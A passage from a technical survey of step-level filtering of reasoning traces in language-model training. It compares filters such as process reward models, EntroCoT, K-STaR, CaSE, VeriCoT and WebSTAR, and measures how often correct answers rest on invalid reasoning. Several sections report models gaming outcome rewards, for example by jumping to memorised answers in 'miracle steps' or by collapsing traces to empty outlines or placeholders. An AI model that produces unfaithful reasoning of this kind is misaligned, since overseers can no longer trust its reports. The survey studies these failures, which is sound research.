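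3. Both sets are the same size and, ideally, cover the same problems. The simplest way to arrange this is to drop traces at random from the answer-only set.
4. The experiment measures accuracy and step validity separately, and the judge of validity is not the checker that did the filtering.

None of the experiments described below meets all four conditions, but they fail in different ways, and some failures matter more than others.

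### An early comparison with human raters

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared answer-based and step-based selection on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model by repeatedly sampling traces, selecting some and training a new model on those. One version kept the traces with correct answers, as STaR does. The others kept the trace that a learned checker scored highest. The checker was either a PRM trained on human judgements of the steps or an outcome reward model (ORM) trained to predict at each step whether the final answer would be correct.

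Some runs began with a model given only five worked examples in its prompt, and others with a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a learned checker helped choose one. Two human raters then looked for mistakes in the solutions with correct answers. The lower figure in the last column counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the higher figure counts those in which either did.

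| Starting point | Rule for selecting traces | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed share of correct answers (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Correct answer | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Five examples | Highest ORM score | 13.8 | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 |
| Human solutions | Correct answer | 14.2 | 3.7 | 0.5–6.9 |
| Human solutions | Highest ORM score | 12.7 | 3.4 | 0.0–6.8 |
| Human solutions | Highest PRM score | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 |

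For models that started from five examples, selecting by ORM score instead of by answer cut the flawed share by more than half. The ORM was trained only on answers, but its predictions agreed with the PRM's human step labels 85% of the time and with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time, which helps explain why it improved the steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer in advance. They conclude that a low rate of trace errors requires either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates it.

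The ranges weaken this conclusion. The apparent improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% comes entirely from errors that only one rater noticed. If only errors noticed by both raters count, the flawed share is 2.1% with answer-based selection and 2.6% with the ORM. Once a model had learned from human solutions, all three rules led to nearly the same flawed share, although the two learned checkers reduced wrong answers by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The learned checkers also replaced the answer check, whereas a step filter adds a second test.

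### How newer filters judge the steps

Newer filters are automatic, but they differ considerably in what they check.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntroCoT* (a different group from StructReward's), test whether each part of a trace helps a smaller model reach the answer. DeepSeek-R1 first reads the trace and measures how uncertain it is about each next token. The method cuts the trace into five segments at points of high uncertainty, spread out so that the cuts do not cluster. A four-billion-parameter model then receives the problem and the first segment, writes eight continuations, and does the same after the second, third and fourth segments. If âₖ is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer after k segments, the filter keeps the trace only when

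â₁ ≤ â₂ ≤ â₃ ≤ â₄

It never tests the last segment, which may contain the answer.

One of their examples of a flawed positive shows the kind of error the test is meant to catch. Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids containing 5% zinc and x 1-gram antacids containing 15% zinc, for a total of 0.65 grams of zinc. The trace counts only one of the larger tablets and solves 0.1 + 0.15x = 0.65, which gives 3.67. It then rounds down to 3 because nobody takes a fraction of a tablet. With both tablets, the equation is 0.2 + 0.15x = 0.65, and x is exactly 3. Most continuations from the faulty equation would probably end in the wrong number, so the success rate should drop and the filter should reject the trace. But the filter would accept a faulty step that reliably leads to the right answer.

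*K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026) instead filters traces by how much they agree with other successful traces. The model lists the facts and rules it needs for a question, for example that regular pay and overtime pay have to be added. It writes five such lists and then ten traces for each list, marking which item each step uses. The method discards traces with wrong answers and keeps the list whose traces succeeded most often. It then scores each remaining trace by how common its items and the transitions between them are among the other correct traces, and keeps up to three traces per question. This favours traces that resemble the majority, so a popular shortcut scores higher than a valid but unusual method.

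*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces CaSE, a method in which a language model judges the steps one at a time. The judge sees each step with only the question and the earlier steps, so it cannot rate a bad step as good because the solution later works out. It decides whether the step addresses a necessary part of the problem and whether it follows from what came before. The researchers treat both properties as distinct from correctness, so a relevant, coherent step can still contain a mistake.

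*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest test. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the step follows from the statements already accepted. If it does not, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, a trace might use Charlie's birth year, 2005, to conclude that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver accepts this only after the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A trace fails if any step contradicts earlier statements, lacks sufficient premises or cannot be translated. This test comes closest to checking validity as defined here, although a language model still supplies the translations and premises.

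### How much accuracy the filters add

The table compares these filters, and two others that use a PRM, with their baselines. For the first PRM filter, Ye and colleagues combined PROF's ranking of correct traces by average step score with RAFT++, which repeats rejection sampling during training and learns only from correct traces. For the second, Li and Zhang added a PRM to ordinary rejection sampling to compare with their own method. In each row, both training sets come from the same source of traces.

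| Filter | Baseline | Accuracy (%), baseline → filtered | Answer check in both sets | Size of filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROF with RAFT++ | All correct traces out of eight | 37.75 → 39.29 | Yes | Smaller |
| PRM, Llama-3-8B | Rejection sampling by answer | 63.9 → 67.5 | Yes | Unclear |
| K-STaR, Llama-3-8B | K-STaR without step scores | 66.7 → 72.3 | Yes | Unclear |
| EntroCoT, Llama-3.1-8B | Full NuminaMath dataset | 32.5 → 35.2 | No | 44% smaller |
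| EntroCoT, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Full NuminaMath dataset | 40.9 → 46.1 | No | 44% smaller |
| CaSE, 32-billion-parameter model | 1,000 traces chosen by other criteria | 30.0 → 36.7 | No | Same |
| VeriCoT, ProofWriter | Random traces | 47.3 → 51.1 | No | Unclear |
| VeriCoT, BioASQ | Random traces | 78.5 → 79.7 | No | Unclear |

PROF with RAFT++ comes closest to a fair comparison. Both runs sample eight traces per problem and train only on correct ones. The filtered run uses fewer of these and scores 1.5 points higher, a believable but modest gain. Sampling eight traces instead of four, with no step check, had already raised accuracy by more, from 35.27% to 37.75%. The experiment also lacks a run that drops correct traces at random, so some of the benefit could come simply from training on fewer traces. When Ye and colleagues made that comparison with GRPO, random dropping was slightly better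 than no dropping.

Among comparisons where both versions check the answer, K-STaR reports the largest gain, but extra training rounds may have inflated it. On CommonsenseQA, the answer-only version scored 72.3% and the full method 78.6%. In a separate experiment with the same model, the full method scored 73.2% after one round of sampling and training, and reached 78.6% only after five. If Li and Zhang trained the answer-only version for a single round, the step scores added 0.9 points on this test instead of 6.3. The results with a PRM do not raise this doubt. Across two models and two methods of rejection sampling, adding a PRM improved average accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points.

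Li and Zhang also tried the step scores without the answer check. Average accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.7% for the answer check alone. The step scores did better on CommonsenseQA (76.8% vs. 72.3%) and worse on GSM8K (52.6% vs. 57.1%). This could be because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess, but the answer check did slightly better on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no and even easier to guess.

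EntroCoT gained accuracy with much less data, so the size of the training set cannot explain its advantage. The missing answer check might explain it, because the baseline used the full datasets as published, including any wrong reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, good continuations do not reach it, and the filter can remove the trace for that reason alone. The gains on a second dataset, MetaMathQA, were smaller, at 2.3 and 2.4 points. About half of each gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

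Li and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of their filter, which came closest to a null result among these experiments. One version cut the traces at random points, and the other cut them at uncertain points but did not spread the cuts out. Both still required the success rate never to fall and discarded large parts of the data. Compared with training on everything, they raised average accuracy in four of eight cases, by at most 0.7 points, and lowered it in the other four, by up to 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that a badly placed cut leaves an error and its correction in the same segment, so the test misses the error. That is plausible, but it means the filter's benefit depends on developers placing the cuts well.

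For the CaSE comparison, Do and colleagues chose 1,000 traces in which every step passed from a pool of 159,000 generated by Gemini. The baseline was s1K, 1,000 traces that other researchers had chosen from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. Do and colleagues report that their selection beat both s1K and a random selection. All the accuracy scores they list are multiples of 1/90, which suggests three runs on a test with 30 problems. If so, the largest model improved from 27 to 33 correct answers out of 90, and the smallest from 15 to 17. The selection rule does not check final answers separately, so the filtered set may also have contained more correct answers.

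Correct answers clearly contributed to VeriCoT's gains over random traces, which were 3.8 points on ProofWriter and 1.2 on BioASQ, or 2.5 on average. The teacher model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 75.8% of ProofWriter questions correctly, but 94.1% of the traces that passed verification had correct answers. On BioASQ the figures were 81.4% and 84.3%, so the gain was larger on the dataset where the filter removed more wrong answers. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher proportion of correct answers and recommend the method for data without reference answers. The experiment doesn't show that verifying the steps would help a developer who already has reference answers.

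### Whether the traces improve

There is less evidence that a step filter improves the validity of the trained model's own traces than that it improves accuracy, even though better validity is the least one would expect from it. Models trained on verified traces produced traces that passed VeriCoT's verification no more often than models trained on random traces did. The pass rate on BioASQ was 22.9% in both cases. On ProofWriter it was 23.2% after training on verified traces and 24.6% after training on random ones.

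The pass rate rose only when Feng and colleagues added direct preference optimization, which trained the model to prefer a trace that passed verification over one that failed for the same question. It then reached 26.8% on BioASQ and 27.8% on ProofWriter. This fits the idea that filtering has little effect because the model never sees what to avoid. It also agrees with Puduppully and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on valid traces still produced flawed positives on harder problems.

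Do and colleagues report better traces from their largest model after filtering. The share of traces with only coherent steps rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, and the share with only relevant steps rose from 46.7% to 60.0%. Results for the eight-billion-parameter model were mixed, with coherence up by one point and relevance down by two. CaSE both filtered the training data and scored these traces, so the improvement may partly reflect the model learning traits that CaSE scores highly. An independent judge would be needed to separate this effect from better reasoning.

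### Dropping steps instead of whole traces

Discarding a whole trace is wasteful if most of its steps are good. In long tasks it can also be impossible to find a trace without a bad step. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *WebSTAR* with agents that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They had OpenAI's computer-use model attempt 1,326 tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o judged about 13,300 of the runs successful. Fewer than half of the steps in these runs were correct. If half the steps are correct and errors are independent, a 20-step run has about a one in a million chance of being error-free.

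They therefore filtered the steps separately. Another model, o4-mini, examined each action, considered three alternatives and gave a score from 0 to 10. It marked down actions that were harmless but slower than an alternative, so its standard was stricter than correctness. A step with a score above 5 counts in training, and the others do not. With mₙ equal to 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the training loss is

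L = −Σ mₙ log P(step n | task, earlier steps, recent screenshots)

The bad steps stay in the trace as context, but the model is never trained to repeat them. It still learns the correct action that follows a wrong click, so it can learn to recover from mistakes.

In tests on ten websites, a seven-billion-parameter model completed 29.9% of tasks when trained on all 97,000 steps from successful runs, and 39.6% when trained on only the 46,000 good steps. Filtering also raised first-attempt success rates by 2 to 9 points on two other sets of web tasks, across two model sizes. The researchers also compared different cutoffs with the training set fixed at 100,000 steps, which satisfies the third condition for a fair comparison.

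| Score cutoff | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 29.7 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 42.5 |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 5 added almost 14 points with the same amount of data, and raising it further added nothing. This is stronger evidence for filtering than any of the results from mathematics, and it suggests that a filter need only remove the clearly bad steps. The filter also need not be very accurate. A person judged 52 of 100 sampled steps to be good. The filter kept 47 of the 100, including 36 of the good ones, which raised the share of good steps to about 77%. He and colleagues measured only whether the trained agents completed more tasks, not whether they took fewer bad steps.

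The result may not carry over to mathematics. A new screenshot shows an agent the current state of the page, so it can act correctly regardless of how it got there. In a mathematical trace, later steps build on earlier ones and can inherit their errors. If step 4 contains a false equation and step 5 solves it correctly, a checker that looks at step 5 alone may pass it, and the model will learn to build on false equations. Yang and colleagues use a rule that would prevent this by counting any step that relies on an earlier error as wrong, but the checker has to track which steps depend on which.

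Deleting a bad step can also make a trace harder to follow, because if that step introduced a number that a later step uses, the reader no longer knows where the number came from. Even so, Do and colleagues removed bad steps from 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and reported higher accuracy from fine-tuning on the edited traces than on the unedited ones. They saw larger gains from selecting whole traces, but those traces came from Gemini, so the two results do not show which approach is better.

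Developers can also repair faulty steps. Li and colleagues propose rewriting a rejected trace from the point where the success rate first falls, then testing it again. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a stronger model corrects faulty steps with as few changes as possible. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from traces with correct answers and have a language model add a formal check, written as code, to each part of the reasoning. They run the code and compare its output with the model's prediction. If the two differ only slightly, the model rewrites the reasoning to match the real output. If they differ substantially, the researchers discard the check.

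A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these traces averaged 49.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for one trained on the same problems with ordinary traces. Only part of this gain can come from cleaner steps, because the first model also writes and runs code while it answers. The baseline was also weak, since training on ordinary traces reduced the model's score on MATH-500 from 60.2% to 56.6%.

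### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback is lost data. EntroCoT discarded 13% of MetaMathQA and 44% of NuminaMath. VeriCoT is much stricter, and only 45% of traces passed on ProofWriter, 25% on BioASQ and 15% on a set of questions about tax law. Many traces failed because VeriCoT could not connect a step to a premise or translate it into logic, which doesn't prove that the step was wrong. A developer can replace the lost traces by sampling more, but both the sampling and the checking take computing power. Li and colleagues used 96 graphics processors to sample continuations and another 64 to measure uncertainty. Given Ye and colleagues' results with RAFT++, a fair test should compare step filtering with using the same computing power to sample more traces and check only the answers. Small checkers can reduce the computing power needed. He and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter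 model to imitate o4-mini's scores. Compared with using o4-mini itself, this gave similar results for their larger agent and about three points lower for the smaller one on the main test.

Filtering is also more likely to remove every correct-answer trace for a hard problem, because hard problems have fewer of them. The invented checker at the start of this section rejects 28% of correct-answer traces. If a problem has four such traces and the checker's decisions are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.6%. If it has only one, the chance is 28%. The real difference would probably be larger, since flawed positives are more common on hard problems. Ranking avoids this if it always keeps at least one correct-answer trace per problem, but the reasoning in that trace may be flawed.

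EntroCoT's test has a similar bias for a different reason. If the small model solves a problem in all eight attempts from every starting point, the success rate never falls and the trace passes. On a harder problem, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Suppose each segment helps, and the real rate rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%. Random variation will still make the measured rate fall at some point almost two-thirds of the time, and the filter will then reject the trace. The method also sets aside problems on which every continuation fails, because the failures could mean either that the problem is very hard or that the trace is misleading. A small model might learn the most from good solutions to these problems.

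Requiring every step to pass also favours short traces. If a checker accepts each valid step with a probability of 98%, a valid trace has an 82% chance of passing with 10 steps, 36% with 50 and 13% with 100. PROF similarly favours shorter traces by penalising those with 30 or more steps. Yu and colleagues report that most studies find longer traces to be better training material, although one found that accuracy falls again when traces become too long for the task. A filter could therefore remove errors and still make the data worse. Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which traces paraphrased by a language model were better training data than human-written ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

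Filtering is especially likely to remove traces that contain a mistake and its correction, because many checkers reject a trace for a single wrong line. Removing these traces leaves a dataset without mistakes, so a model trained on it has no examples of how to notice and fix one.

Filters can also make traces more alike. Li and Zhang repeated their cycle of sampling, filtering and training five times on CommonsenseQA. The share of the model's listed facts and rules that were distinct fell from 92% to 62%, while the share of traces that closely resembled others rose from 0% to 42%. Accuracy rose nine points in the first three rounds but only half a point in the last two. Answer-only selection can also reduce variety, so without the same measurements for it, it is unclear how much of the change the step scores caused. But a score that rewards common facts and transitions would probably make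 traces more alike. Ye and colleagues warn of a similar risk with PRMs, which may give higher scores to certain styles of reasoning or certain languages and so filter out valid solutions that look unfamiliar.

The form of the check can also change how a model works. Cao and colleagues at first required an explicit verdict, such as "proved" or "disproved", after every part of a trace. Models trained on this data began to avoid ordinary arithmetic. To add two numbers, they would state a result and use a solver to confirm it instead of calculating the sum. Their mathematics scores fell, then recovered when Cao and colleagues let the model calculate directly and kept formal checks for logical steps.

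## How often correct answers rest on invalid steps

The case for checking steps depends on how common flawed positives are, which several groups have measured, and on whether answer-only training gets rid of them. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude judge the ones with correct answers, 26.28% of which it found to contain flawed reasoning. One of their examples is a problem about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One coin is counterfeit, and the problem asks for the fewest weighings on a balance that will find it. The model's solution compares the 1- and 2-gram coins with the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would weigh 3 and 8 grams even if all the coins were genuine, so the deductions based on this weighing are baseless, but the solution still reaches the correct answer of two.

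Ding and colleagues got their estimate of 20% to 40% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Outside mathematics, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *ReTraceQA*, themselves read 2,421 traces from seven models with one to eight billion parameters answering commonsense questions. The table lists these results alongside the human judgements that Mang and colleagues collected.

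| Study | Model | Problems | Judge | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Claude | 26% |
| Ding and colleagues | Three models, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after answer-only training | Four mathematics benchmarks | People | 38% |
| Molfese and colleagues | Seven models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Four commonsense datasets | People | 24–42% |

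The last row is a conversion, because Molfese and colleagues use a different denominator. Their headline figure is 14% to 24%, which they describe in one place as a share of all traces and in another as a share of flawed traces. Their other results fit only the first description. Checking only the answers missed 26% to 37% of the flawed traces, which could hardly happen if at most 24% of them had correct answers. The next table converts the figures using the number of correct answers in each dataset.

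| Dataset | Answer format | Flawed positives, % of all traces | Flawed positives, % of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 16.3 | 24 |
| OpenBookQA | Four options | 14.7 | 26 |
| QASC | Eight options | 16.6 | 31 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 24.0 | 42 |

"Flawed" also covers more here than in mathematics, because the annotators counted false statements about the world, such as the claim that wolves do not live in the Arctic. These made up 42% to 62% of the errors, depending on the dataset, and faulty inferences made up about a third. The researchers' example of a faulty inference starts from the correct statement that salt lowers the freezing point of water but concludes that this makes ice form more easily. The models often went through the options one by one, so a false statement about an option they would have rejected anyway need not affect the answer.

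The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning falls steeply with model size. Molfese and colleagues also had o1-mini judge new traces from the same seven models. Comparing each model's accuracy with and without the requirement of sound reasoning suggests that the reasoning was flawed in about 52% of correct answers from Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The high share for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, is unsurprising because it answered only 54% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, little better than chance.

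### What the flaws look like

The 38% rate includes errors of very different severity. Four annotators sorted the flawed positives from Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained Qwen3-4B into the six types mentioned in the first section. The examples below come from the researchers' descriptions of the types and from traces they examined.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The trace sees a value repeat once and declares the whole sequence periodic. | 21 |
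| Outcome irrelevance | The trace rounds too early, but the question asks for so few digits that the error disappears. | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | The trace rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without first requiring x to be positive. | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | The trace assumes that an unknown function is linear, and it happens to be. | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | The trace finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. | 22 |
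| Miracle steps | The trace's own equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct value, x = 73. | 21 |

Neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance account for 49 of the 131 cases. A teacher might take off one mark for many of these. If the counts are representative, excluding both types would reduce the flawed share from 38% to about 24%. That is still a lot, and most of the remaining cases are arguments that would fail on a slightly different problem.

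A single trace can contain several types of error. One problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. After two failed guesses, the model tries the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1, then tries to prove that no other pair works and confuses applying f twice with squaring n. An answer matcher accepts the solution because the final answer is correct.

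To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach the answers without any reasoning. They made it give only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to collect 64 candidates per problem. The correct answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had another type of flaw.

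They suggest that the model had memorised many of the answers in pretraining, and that when a derivation is failing, it can still reach the correct answer by jumping to the remembered result. They consider other explanations less likely because the problems are too hard for the model to solve reliably even with written reasoning, and the answers range too widely for blind guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

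The comparison between types of flaw is weaker than the overall finding. If it covers the 21 miracle steps in the table, the gap between 83% and 63% amounts to about four cases. The analysis also has no comparison with problems that the model solved validly, whose answers may be just as easy to recall. Some of the candidate answers look more like estimates than memories, such as 807, 808 and 810 for a problem whose answer is 809. Mang and colleagues accept that the link with memorisation is only a correlation.

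The result weakens one practical argument for answer-only training, whether the model remembers the answer or estimates it. Developers can reduce lucky guesses by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess, but this helps little if the model can produce the answer before it starts to reason. An outcome reward then reinforces the shortcut whenever the derivation fails but the answer is correct.

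Larger models make the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues gave four of them 32 questions and had annotators check the solutions that reached correct answers. The annotators found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). These percentages don't estimate how often the models go wrong in general, because the researchers picked questions that their own four-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Each model also answered each question only once, and o4-mini often wrote so little that the annotators struggled to assess its method. All four models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the stronger models that have replaced them.

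The exercise does show that on some questions, good models skip the same hard part as a weak one. One such question is how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. Claude found the right pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and answered that there was only one. GPT-5 simplified the equation without checking whether a denominator might be zero.

### Whether answer-only training reduces the share

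Results from Wen and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues appear to conflict on whether outcome rewards improve reasoning. Wen and colleagues measured progress with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The usual metric, Pass@K, requires only a correct answer, so a weak model with enough attempts can score well by luck. Wen and colleagues report that training with an outcome reward raises CoT-Pass@K and conclude that it implicitly promotes correct reasoning, in line with their theorem that outcome rewards favour valid traces. In Ding and colleagues' outcome-reward run, however, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

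Both can be right because they measure different things. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% during training while the flawed share stays at 30%. The accuracy figures are invented, and the last row assumes that valid traces always reach the correct answer.

| Share of attempts | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 60% |
| Correct answer, valid trace | 14% | 42% |
| Correct answer, flawed trace | 6% | 18% |
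| Flawed share of correct answers | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that an invalid trace succeeds (ε) | 7% | 31% |

Valid solutions and flawed positives both triple, and the increase in valid solutions would count as a large improvement under CoT-Pass@K. In this example, training makes the model both reason validly more often and guess better, the two possibilities raised in the first section. The last row shows that an invalid trace becomes more than four times as likely to reach a correct answer.

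CoT-Pass@K is also lenient when K is large. If 5% of a model's attempts have both a correct answer and valid reasoning, the chance of at least one such attempt in 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The model could score this well even if most of its correct answers rested on invalid steps. A high score shows that the model can produce a valid solution, but not how likely any single trace is to be valid.

The two studies found more similar shares of correct answers with flawed reasoning than their conclusions suggest. Wen and colleagues found a median valid share of about 0.7 on nearly mastered problems, which leaves about 30% flawed. Ding and colleagues found the same figure in their run, although the two groups used different judges and summarised the results differently.

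The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning can stay roughly constant overall even as it falls on both easy and hard problems. This can happen because, as a model improves, more of its correct answers come from hard problems, where flawed reasoning is most common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. Before training, it gets 40 easy answers right, 10 of them with flawed reasoning, and 5 hard answers right, 3 of them flawed. After training, it gets 80 easy answers right, 16 of them flawed, and 40 hard answers right, 20 of them flawed. The flawed share falls from 25% to 20% on easy problems and from 60% to 50% on hard ones, but rises from 29% to 30% overall.

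A flat curve means that a correct answer picked at random late in training is as likely to rest on flawed reasoning as one picked at the start, though the reasoning on any given problem may have changed. This overall rate is what matters for monitoring or teaching.

### Whether training gives the trace any work to do

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote the fine-tuning survey, tested answer-only training on many more tasks. They asked whether the model uses its trace to reach the answer and whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone, but they did not look for invalid steps.

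The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts a trace of T tokens after the first k and makes the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. With JS as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart,

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

The sum runs over every cutting point. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, the probabilities are about equal and CIR is close to 0. If the answer becomes likely only near the end, CIR is high.

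For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the original question and once without it. A trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. They note that this test is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises, with a separate run for each task. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that required applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy improved, but its traces shrank to outlines that listed the operations without carrying them out. In a more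 extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace for a logic puzzle called futoshiki became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

Traces like these might not count as flawed positives, because an outline with no calculations contains no false step, and a checker that looks for errors may pass it. The share of flawed positives therefore doesn't measure one way that answer-only training can make traces worse.

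The likely cause is that the model did not need the trace on these tasks. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was on average 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. An outcome reward can shape a trace only if the trace's content affects the answer, and it apparently did not on the first group of tasks.

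In mathematics, by contrast, answer-only training raised accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH dataset from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This agrees with the wider pattern in the 3B model, where CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, and supports Wen and colleagues' view that outcome rewards can improve reasoning when the problem requires it.

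Neither measure tests validity, however, as the researchers' own example of improvement on MATH shows. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with area 4.5. After training, the model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 and gets 4.5. The trace is longer and more concrete than the one from before training, and a reader can follow it to the correct answer, but it is a flawed positive because the triangle's area matches the square's only by numerical coincidence.

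Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They did this for eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to 0, training on the text of the traces but not on the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Expert traces | None | 2 or 8 | 64 | 512 |
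|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | 0.05 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SR | below 0.1 | 0.45–0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Once the model had learned to write out its work, the outcome reward preserved and strengthened the habit. In answer-only training, a few dozen good examples may therefore achieve much of what developers want from a step check, at least in making traces usable.

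The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same, though it rose more slowly at first. Because the rewards are simply added together, wrong answers can still earn the extra points, a design that worked badly for search agents and proof-writing models. Here it did no obvious harm to accuracy, but rewarding a model for relying on its trace did not ensure that the trace was sound. Some traces contain specific details but make no sense. For example, a model trained with the CIR reward was asked how many swaps are needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Its trace lists about 40 unexplained three-digit numbers and ends with the answer 557.

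### Why the measurements disagree

The share of correct answers found to have flawed reasoning depends heavily on the judge. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro both assessed 859 correct answers from Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained and grade-trained models. The table shows the share that each judge considered flawed, calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini |
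|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All four | 859 | 35% | 45% |

On MATH500, Gemini's rate is more than double the human rate. Differences of this size could account for most of the spread in the rates at the start of this section. They explain less about trends, because a judge that is equally harsh throughout training would make a decline look smaller but not hide it completely. A falling share would look constant only if the judge became harsher during training. That could happen if traces get longer, since each extra step gives the judge another chance to flag a valid step by mistake, and if the judge counts mistakes that the model later corrects, as Ding and colleagues' judge does.

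Problem difficulty matters at least as much as the choice of judge. When the same people judged the same two models, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 14% on MATH500 to 53% on OlympiadBench. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because AIME problems are generally harder than AMC problems but had a slightly lower rate. The kind of question probably matters too. Some olympiad problems ask for all solutions to an equation. Even if the solutions are easy to find, a model that lists them all without proving there are no others has given a correct answer with an incomplete argument.

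Answer format has a clear effect at the extremes. The yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA had the highest flawed share of the four commonsense datasets, and Ding and colleagues' outcome-trained 32-billion-parameter model had a far higher flawed share on four-option science questions than on AIME problems. Between the extremes, a wider range of possible answers does not consistently lower the flawed share. QASC, with eight options, has a higher flawed share than CommonsenseQA, with five, and OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, has the highest rate in the table above. An answer that is hard to guess can still be easy to recall, or to find by trying a few simple candidates.

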